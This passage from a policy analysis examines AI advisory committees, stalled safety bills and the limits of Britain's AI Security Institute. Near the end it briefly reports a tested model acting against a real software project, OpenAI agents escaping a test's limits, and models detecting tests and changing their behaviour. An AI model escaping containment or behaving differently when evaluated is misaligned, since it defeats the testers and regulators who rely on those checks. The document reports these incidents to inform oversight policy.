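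Lieu justified the commission by saying that Congress "must not stay on the sidelines", but that "there is much we as Members of Congress don't know about AI." He had recently signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so he is unlikely to have wanted delay. A trade association for technology companies also welcomed the bill. Companies could have supported it because they hoped for sensible rules, or because a commission would postpone any rules by at least several months.

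The bill died without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025, so Congress never created the committee. If the bill had passed in the summer of 2023, legislators would have had proposals for binding rules by the summer of 2024.

### The Senate's nine forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private "insight forums" with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues between September and December 2023, where senators heard from company leaders, academics and campaigners. The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, the figure that the National Security Commission had proposed three years earlier. After eight months on the subject, they asked the Senate's legislative committees to work out when the law should require an AI model to be evaluated before its release. Stark calls this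 kind of referral policy refinement.

Kak and Myers West, who run AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, called the forums "a stalling tactic". They said the process had diverted the momentum for regulation into private meetings dominated by industry. They wanted rules requiring companies to show their products were safe before releasing them. They also objected to the $32 billion, because they thought much of it would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure.

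The timing supports them, because the roadmap came out less than six months before a general election, when little time remained to pass anything controversial. That Congress ended without an AI safety law. The roadmap was also more precise about funding than about rules, which resembles the displacement described earlier, in which ministers fund research and let a testing bill lapse.

But the forums could have stalled a law only if senators had been ready to pass one. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in September 2023 that developers of advanced models should need a licence, but their plan was an outline with no date for a vote. Congress neither regulated nor provided the $32 billion, so legislators did not settle for research money in place of regulation. The forums probably took up some months in which supporters of regulation could have pressed for a bill, though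 it is doubtful that one would have passed.

### The House task force

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed 24 members to a task force on AI, led by Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Its report, published that December, contained 89 recommendations. It favoured small steps and left most regulation to the agencies that already oversaw each industry, such as medicine or finance. Both parties could accept this more easily than a new testing law. But the report came too late for the Congress that had asked for it, which ended about two weeks later.

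In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had not been on the task force, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before the bill is introduced. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework so far for the most advanced models. The draft would make US CAISI a regulator and authorise $100 million a year for it, about ten times its 2026 budget. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Private auditors licensed by US CAISI would check how well each company controlled its risks.

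In return, the draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Bullock thinks this makes the bill harmful overall as written, because courts might read it as cancelling far more than the few state laws it would replace. Bullock also points out that a company would not have to improve its precautions even if an auditor found them inadequate.

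The announcement of a new model, Mythos, seems to have done more than the task force to get Trahan to sign on to this draft. The task force may have given Obernolte, its co-chairman, expertise and contacts, and he wrote half of the draft. But he had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its cyber abilities had motivated her. It came in April 2026, sixteen months after the task force reported.

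### Senator Cruz's commission

Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for AI policy in September 2025 that was mainly about removing rules. Cruz had already tried to stop states from regulating AI through a provision in a budget bill, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity* lists defending human dignity and bringing bioethics back into federal policy as the framework's last item.

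In July 2026 Cruz and the Democrat Raphael Warnock turned that item into a bill for a US Commission on Human Dignity. The president, congressional leaders and legislative committees would appoint its 17 members, experts in subjects such as ethics, religion, medicine and technology. The members would hold hearings and publish advice on AI, robotics and biotechnology until 2032, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). The commission would have no power to regulate.

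States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) put the proposed commission's budget at $2 million a year for five years and included the views of two ethics specialists. Vardit Ravitsky of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, supported the commission but wanted it to include AI developers, because the other members would need people who understood the technology. Julian Jonker of the University of Pennsylvania thought the commission's emphasis on bioethics left out job losses, deepfakes and the environmental effects of data centres. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their statement mentions testing models for dangerous abilities.

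Cruz's other work that summer makes it harder to argue that this was a way to look concerned about AI while removing the rules on it. He was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and nobody proposed that these talks should wait for the commission. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would have required developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and would have let the government block the release of unsafe ones.

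Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled, and by late September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The bill for the commission will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

### Federal law in late 2026

Congress has passed very little AI law, and most of it has come through the annual defence act (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). By Lawfare's count, it has passed only one major AI bill since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This appears to be the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's list of selected bills, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives websites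 48 hours to remove them, but it does not require anyone to test an AI model.

In September 2026 senators had three more AI proposals: a kill switch for AI systems, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none had a date for a vote. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that included a federal role in testing.

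The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and several of them want a new committee. Ben Ray Luján called for a Senate select committee on AI in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper suggested one again in a letter after the election (Senator Hickenlooper's office 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the party's Senate leadership, would prefer a joint committee of both chambers.

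These plans differ from the 2023 forums because they call for laws and a committee at the same time. Hickenlooper asked for a plan for regulation on the first day of the new majority. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen would start by moving existing bipartisan bills, including compulsory independent evaluation of the leading companies. A spokesperson for Schumer also promised "comprehensive legislation". If Democrats put off the early votes until the committee has met, AI Now's complaint about the forums will apply again.

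In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the commerce secretary, calls for an advisory commission to help Congress design AI regulation. Its members would include legislators, former officials, AI developers and independent experts, and it would have six months to produce a first report. The commission would work out what permanent powers the government needs and who should be liable when something goes wrong. Baird wants the government to begin safety reviews and place independent reviewers inside companies straight away, without waiting for the commission.

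In the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up another committee, the AI Futures Steering Committee, by April 2026. The committee must assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Its subject is the Pentagon's own policy, so its advice would not by itself create duties for companies.

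### Bills that die in legislative committees

When people say that an AI bill "died in committee", they usually mean a legislative committee. Congress sends almost every bill to one automatically. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. A chair who does neither can kill a bill without asking for advice or giving a reason.

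Khan, Rushdi and Akengin followed 150 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2017 to August 2025 and found that 89 of them, or 59 percent, had stalled in legislative committees. Another 26 received no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but did not get a vote. Congress passed three, none of them on AI safety, and rejected one.

These figures add up to 146, so four bills are missing. The study also gives the share of AI bills passed or declined as 4.23 percent, compared with 6.25 percent of all bills, but four out of 150 is 2.7 percent. These errors don't change the broad finding. But some of the "stalled" bills still had more than a year left in August 2025, so the final share that failed in committee could differ.

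The study's most surprising result is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall (p = .027). Khan and colleagues suggest that broad coalitions cause more debate. But they tested 12 factors, and with that many tests, one will often look significant by chance. The usual correction, which they say they applied, would require a p-value below about .004, so this result isn't a good reason for supporters of a testing bill to turn away co-sponsors.

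None of the 89 bills is evidence about advisory committees. In most cases nobody referred the proposal to experts, so the government had no report to act on or ignore. The only bill that can cause confusion is the National AI Commission Act, which proposed an advisory committee and failed in a legislative committee.

If anything, the figures show that legislators who want to shelve an AI bill rarely need an advisory committee. According to Lawfare, about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress went to the committee that Cruz chairs, more than twice the share of any other committee. In the summer of 2026 Cruz cancelled a markup on AI, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Khan and colleagues recommend special legislative committees for AI to clear the backlog, but these would help only if their chairs wanted to advance the bills.

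### California's working group

The best example of a committee that led to a law comes from California. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Several large AI companies and investors opposed it.

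Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. On the same day he asked a group of experts to help the state develop better rules. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group.

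The governor's expert group published a draft report in March 2025 and its final report in June, less than nine months after he vetoed SB 1047. The group had looked like a way to shelve the issue, because the governor had sided with the industry and chosen the experts himself, and one of them, Li, had publicly criticised the bill. The experts recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents and protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders assess the models. They did not endorse any bill.

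Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. Within a month of the final report, Wiener added rules on transparency and incidents that drew on it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The two bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
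|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Duty to prevent disasters | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
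| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees generally | Protection mainly for employees who work on serious risks |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

The provisions that remained mostly require companies to disclose information to the public or the state. The provisions that would have let the state judge a company's decisions were removed, and the fines became much smaller. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first serious violation and $30 million for a second if the computing for a model cost $100 million.

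Bullock approves of SB 53's light touch but notes that a company can comply without revealing anything useful. For example, xAI's published framework describes its precautions only in general terms. A state could learn little from it about whether a model is dangerous, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

The working group was not responsible for every provision that was dropped. It had supported assessment by outsiders, and a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Responsibility for dropping the duty of care is harder to assign, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 before the group began work and Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

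Newsom vetoed the first bill openly, so he didn't shelve it in the sense used here. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote, but it had not overridden any governor for more than forty years, so the realistic alternative to the working group was for Wiener to try again without it. Tama's research suggests that the group had two advantages, because the executive appointed it and gave it a fairly narrow task. The group also made it easier for Newsom to change position, because he could say that experts had answered his objections.

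After SB 53, New York and Illinois passed laws with nearly the same transparency rules, Bullock says, and Obernolte and Trahan copied parts of it almost word for word into their federal draft. Illinois also requires audits, which California had dropped. But the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient.

### Other states and Australia

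Study groups in several other states have produced less. Alabama appointed a commission on AI in 2019, and two years later its legislature created a permanent council to give further advice. New York also created a temporary commission in 2019, to study how to regulate AI, robotics and automation, but the state's main AI safety law came six years later and did not originate with the commission. In Georgia, a committee of state senators studied AI in 2024, and the following year the senate set up another on social media, AI and children.

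These groups covered broad subjects and had no testing bill to consider. Their record gives reason to doubt that study leads to legislation, but it does not show that anyone used the groups to stop a law.

Australia comes closer to the critics' account. In February 2024 the government appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise it on rules for high-risk AI. That September it proposed ten compulsory "guardrails", one of which would have made developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Then a new minister took over. In a national AI plan published in December 2025, the government dropped the idea of separate compulsory rules, relied on existing laws and promised about 30 million Australian dollars for an AI safety institute.

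Australian news outlets have reported that the government also abandoned a permanent advisory body meant to succeed the temporary group. If so, ministers shelved both the proposal and the committee. They explained why they preferred existing laws, so this was partly an open change of policy. It also fits the pattern Schwab and colleagues found, in which an institute is created instead of an expected legal duty.

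### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the commissions proposed by Lieu and Cruz, which were never created, and the state study groups, which had no particular proposal to consider.

| | Did coverage fade? | Did a decision come later? | Did the government follow the advice? | Did it displace a rival proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | No pending bill to follow | No sign of it | 19 proposals in one act, but not the $32 billion | No sign of it |
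| Senate forums | Not measured | Perhaps by eight months | No $32 billion and no testing law | Possibly the licensing plan |
| House task force | Not measured | Perhaps by ten months | No safety law; one co-chairman's draft 18 months later | No sign of it |
| California working group | Not measured | New law a year after the veto | Largely, but without outside assessment | No; the governor had already vetoed SB 1047 |
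| Australian expert group | Not measured | 22 months, then no compulsory rules | Not on compulsory rules | Possibly, in favour of an institute |

The first column is nearly empty because nobody appears to have counted articles about these proposals the way Sulitzeanu-Kenan did for British scandals. A count would also be hard to interpret, because new models kept AI in the news throughout, so coverage of AI could rise while coverage of one bill fell sharply.

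A new AI safety law for developers clearly followed in only one of the five cases. Even in a random sample of AI committees, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 70 percent. These five are not a random sample, but well-known and mostly American cases. Two of the groups consisted of sitting legislators, unlike the advisory commissions that Tama studied.

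The entries for delay and displacement also depend on what legislators would have done without a committee. The record since 2024 suggests that Congress would have done much the same. The forums and the task force had finished by the end of that year, and two years later Congress still had not passed a safety law, although no advisory committee was holding one up. Party disagreements, the dispute over state laws and the power of a few chairmen better explain the lack of a law.

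New York is a rough comparison for California. Its legislature passed an AI safety bill without a working group in June 2025, a few days before the Californian experts published their final report. That suggests California could have passed a bill without one too. But New York's governor did not sign the bill until December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

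## Whether a research institute can act without legal powers

Unlike California and New York, Britain has no safety law for the developers of the most capable AI models. It relies on AISI, which can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

Supporters of this arrangement think AISI gets so much access because it isn't a regulator and can't fine anyone. A company that shows an unfinished model to a regulator may be giving it evidence for a future fine, so the company's lawyers would want it to share no more than the law requires. In 2025 OpenAI voluntarily showed AISI's testers unfinished models, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to show their models to anyone.

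Critics reply that goodwill can run out, and that ministers who can point to an institute find it easier to put off a law. In April 2026 a written question in Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan, the AI minister, answered that Britain prefers to regulate most AI where people use it, and that AISI's role is to gather evidence and inform government decisions. Narayan thus answered a question about a legal duty partly by describing AISI's role, but that doesn't prove that ministers would have created the duty if AISI had not existed.

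### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model to AISI.

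American officials gave two reasons. One official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the White House had the same policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This concern is reasonable for a model that is good at finding security flaws, since anyone with early access could exploit those flaws before defenders fix them.

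The policy may have been newer than the official implied. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, although US agencies may have tested it first. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the real gap in access was probably longer.

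The reversal also came too late for the three models, which were already on the market. AISI could still test the public versions, but it had lost the chance to find flaws before release. Its 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards took about three months, so even a short interruption can use up the time available for testing.

Developers can now share models with AISI early again, but they don't have to, and the White House could repeat its request. The British government has since publicly offered AISI more money and asked companies to cooperate, but it has not announced a law that would compel them to.

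At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by May 2024 AISI had been unable to get some of them. According to Wired-Gov, the MPs who discovered this wanted the next government to name the developers that refused. Naming them might embarrass a company that had broken its promise, but it would have done little in 2026, when the companies could say that their own government had asked them to wait.

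A British law might not have solved that problem either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would put pressure on a reluctant company. But suppose a developer earns 4 percent of its revenue in Britain and the White House asks it to hold a model back. The developer would probably rather lose a few weeks of British sales than offend a government that controls its exports and buys its products. Instead of testing the model early, Britain would then get it late, and criminals elsewhere could still use it against British targets.

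### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and had AISI publish it. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without humans (recursive self-improvement). They believed, also with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

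The directors also wrote in their letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes this passage and also attributes to the letter a remark that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), that remark is Burnham's own, so the directors may have been more cautious than some headlines suggested.

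AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete unaided was doubling in under five months by February 2026, down from eight, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). With a doubling time of five months, the length of these tasks grows more than fivefold in a year, and 64-fold during a public inquiry of two and a half years.

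The letter is the best public evidence so far that AISI influences ministers. Burnham told MPs that his statement had come from AISI, among others, and from conversations with the heads of AI companies. He called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

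Other events had pushed him in the same direction. He had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. The week before he spoke, a cyber attack that probably involved AI had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

The passages that Burnham read out describe a danger but contain no request for new powers. His own requests to the companies were for voluntary action. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He told MPs that independent experts might work inside the companies, but did not say what would happen if a company refused to admit them.

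Burnham also announced an investigation and three reviews, all about cyber security. One review will consider whether new security rules for essential services should also apply to the government's own services. Unlike the advisory committees discussed so far, the Cabinet committee is made up of ministers, who can settle government policy. But they can also postpone AI legislation if they disagree about it.

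### The frontier AI bill

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It later told MPs that it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules and would establish AISI by an act of Parliament. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes these commitments.

The press reported that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day (Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). If the binding commitments had included the Bletchley promise to submit new models for testing, that testing would have become compulsory. Putting AISI on a statutory footing would not have made testing compulsory on its own, because the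 government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers.

Ministers gradually stopped talking about the bill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister pointed to existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026 the AI minister said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A fortnight later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In his announcement on 30 November, Burnham promised to pass a cyber security bill but did not mention one on frontier AI.

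By the definition used earlier, ministers have shelved the bill, since they have neither rejected nor introduced it in more than two years. The Cabinet committee might still revive it.

It is less clear that AISI displaced the bill. AISI had existed for eight months when Labour promised to legislate, so having an institute did not stop ministers from wanting a law at the time. Disagreement within government and its interest in economic growth are other possible explanations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for economic growth, although it had taken important steps on national security.

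Parliamentary committees did not hold the bill up either, and several of them pressed for action. The MPs who reported in May 2024 wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked powers. The human rights committee called for immediate action in September 2026. Byrne's committee followed in November with the most detailed proposals. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy, among them:

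- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee also proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which resembles the duty of care in the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Burnham's principles of 30 November include independent checks and prompt reporting of incidents. They do not mention liability, whistleblowers or a power to obtain models.

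### Changes of mandate

Ministers can set up an institute without a statute in a few months, and their successors can change its purpose just as quickly. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Neither change needed a vote in Parliament. AISI remained interested in alignment, and launched the Alignment Project five months later.

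The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it US CAISI and made it the AI industry's main contact in government. Its tasks under the new remit are to:

- agree voluntary tests and research with developers
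- help write voluntary standards
- assess risks to national security, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons
- examine foreign AI models for hidden weaknesses
- represent US interests abroad, including against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome

US CAISI's 2026 budget is about $10 million, which typically pays for a few dozen people and is roughly a ninth of AISI's budget. If Congress passed the House draft described earlier, CAISI's purpose would change again and it would become a regulator.

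Joint work with Britain continued after the name change. US CAISI and AISI both tested OpenAI's products in 2025. OpenAI says the American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that it fixed them within one working day. The White House's request of September 2026 did more harm to cooperation than the name change. When two institutes test a model together, each can check the other's results before release. If AISI has to wait for an American review, the developer may release the model before British testers have started.

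The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. These countries can share methods and staff with Britain, but neither has a developer of the most advanced models, so they can't replace the access AISI gets from American companies.

AISI also depends on a few people. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, stepped back from both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair. The government announced this the day before Politico reported the White House's request, and had not yet chosen a new adviser.

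### The Alan Turing Institute

A permanent institute can also lose its sense of purpose. The Alan Turing Institute is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Its main public funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), arranged an independent review of it, and the reviewers found scientific excellence but concluded that its strategic alignment and value for money were not yet satisfactory. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* sets out their main recommendations:

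- a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence
- clearer priorities and stronger governance
- a return to external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with the institute's main partners, including seats on its board
- an agreed way to judge value for money

UKRI accepted that "significant change is needed in some areas". It said it would help the institute's new chief executive develop a plan and measures of success by September 2026, and that independent assessors would then examine them.

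None of these criticisms was about a lack of legal powers. The Turing Institute had good researchers and public money, but the reviewers thought it needed a clearer purpose. AISI has had a narrower task from the start, which makes it easier to judge. That could change if ministers keep giving it new jobs, such as drafting international standards and helping other countries to test models.

The review also had an advantage over most of the committees described earlier, because UKRI pays for part of the institute's work and can attach conditions to the money. This influence could be harmful if a funder wanted an institute to drop inconvenient research. A mission centred on security and defence, for example, allows work on cyber attacks but might make it harder for researchers to justify projects on less immediate alignment problems.

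### Company money, computing and access

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for AI safety research in Britain. Programmes led by Oxford University and University College London will use it to study subjects including the safety of AI agents and of models that anyone can download. Imperial College will also take part. The pledge averages $50 million a year, more than half of AISI's annual budget, but the computing is for university-led research, not AISI.

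Nvidia's pledge does not include grants, so the universities still need money for salaries. Nvidia had not decided which British cloud companies would supply the computing or on what terms, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). The company also plans to invest in five British start-ups, but most work on subjects such as biology and quantum computing.

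How much a company's support threatens researchers' independence depends on what the company sells. Nvidia supplies chips to many AI developers, so it would lose little if researchers found a flaw in one developer's model, but much more if they showed that governments should limit the computing used to train AI. OpenAI, which pays for about a fifth of the Alignment Project, has a more direct interest in research on its own models. In both cases, the greater risk is that researchers will avoid subjects that might annoy the company, rather than that it will order them to change a result.

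The financial part of this dependence is easier to fix. The government could replace OpenAI's £5.6 million, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual spending, but it could not buy early access to a model that OpenAI refused to share. Even an institute that receives no company money could therefore hesitate to publish a damaging result before the next model is due.

Companies can also control what outsiders learn from a test. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect real secrets, such as details that would help an attacker, but readers can't tell which ones do. To reduce this problem, an institute and a developer could agree before a test on what the institute may publish and who will settle disputes. A contract could also prevent a donor of computing credits from withdrawing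 them after a critical report.

### Who checks the testers

In July 2026 a model that AISI was testing acted against a real software project. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted, but the incident raised a question about the institute's own safeguards, because testers working with an unprotected model rely on the barriers around the test to stop whatever it tries.

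OpenAI had similar trouble that same month, when its agents escaped the limits of a test, as the chair of a Commons committee noted in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Byrne's committee wants enforceable rules on how developers contain their models. If the government gave AISI a right to demand unprotected models, it would have good reason to apply similar rules to AISI and to have someone outside AISI inspect its arrangements, since AISI investigated its own test in the July case.

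MPs have also had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. Byrne's committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 and waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when members would be away. The committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained in writing. The dispute was small, but no act of Parliament sets out what AISI must report and to whom.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability under which someone must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences if the conduct is unsatisfactory. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability for medical devices that use AI, because it can order recalls and withdraw a product's authorisation, but acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement. The definition helps to show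 what is missing for AI developers in Britain. AISI can see a model if the developer agrees, and its staff can discuss flaws with the company's engineers, but no one has a specific power to stop the release if the engineers do nothing.

### Comparing the remedies

Several possible remedies address different weaknesses. The third column of the table is an estimate of what each would have done when the White House asked companies to hold back their models.

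| Remedy | What it would fix | Likely effect in September 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory footing | Ministers could not change AISI's purpose on their own | None | Slow to amend when the technology changes |
| Multi-year budget | AISI could plan its staff and computing | None | A later government can cut it |
| Compulsory access | Companies could not refuse a test and still sell in Britain | Some, though they might have delayed British releases | Companies might share only what the law demands |
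| Experts inside companies | Testers could see work long before release | Little without US consent | Experts may become too close to the company |
| Power to stop a release | Companies could not ignore a serious finding | Some, but only for sales in Britain | Ministers need to define an unacceptable risk first |
| Agreement with the United States | AISI would not have to wait for an American review | Probably the most | A later president could abandon it |

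A multi-year budget is the easiest protection to arrange, and AISI already has one until 2030. It protects the institute against a shortage of money, which has not been its main problem. A statutory footing would protect it against a sudden change of purpose like the one in the United States, but neither measure would oblige a developer to hand over a model.

Compulsory access would help, but how much depends on the wording of the law. If a law gave AISI the finished product 30 days before release, a company could comply without providing the prototypes, internal rules and unprotected versions that OpenAI shared voluntarily in 2025. Thirty days is also only a third of the time those tests took. The law would need to specify which versions AISI could demand, how early, and with how much computing power. Even full access would have limits, because recent models can detect a test and change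 their behaviour, as Rost points out.

Parliament could reduce the risk to cooperation by giving the power to stop a release to someone other than AISI. AISI would test the model and publish its findings where safe, and ministers or a regulator would decide how to respond. Byrne's committee likewise said that decisions on acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Companies might still be less open than they are now, because AISI's findings could lead to enforcement. But the argument for a purely voluntary system is weaker after September 2026, when a request from the White House was enough to interrupt that system.

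Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access to unreleased models. It could help British testing firms get established and set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also research ways to verify what developers are doing and trace the actions of AI agents. Much of this work would not require early access. They also advise AISI not to become a research funder, although it already runs three grant schemes. Their plan would keep AISI useful if companies stopped cooperating, but ministers would still need another way to learn what a new model could do before its release.
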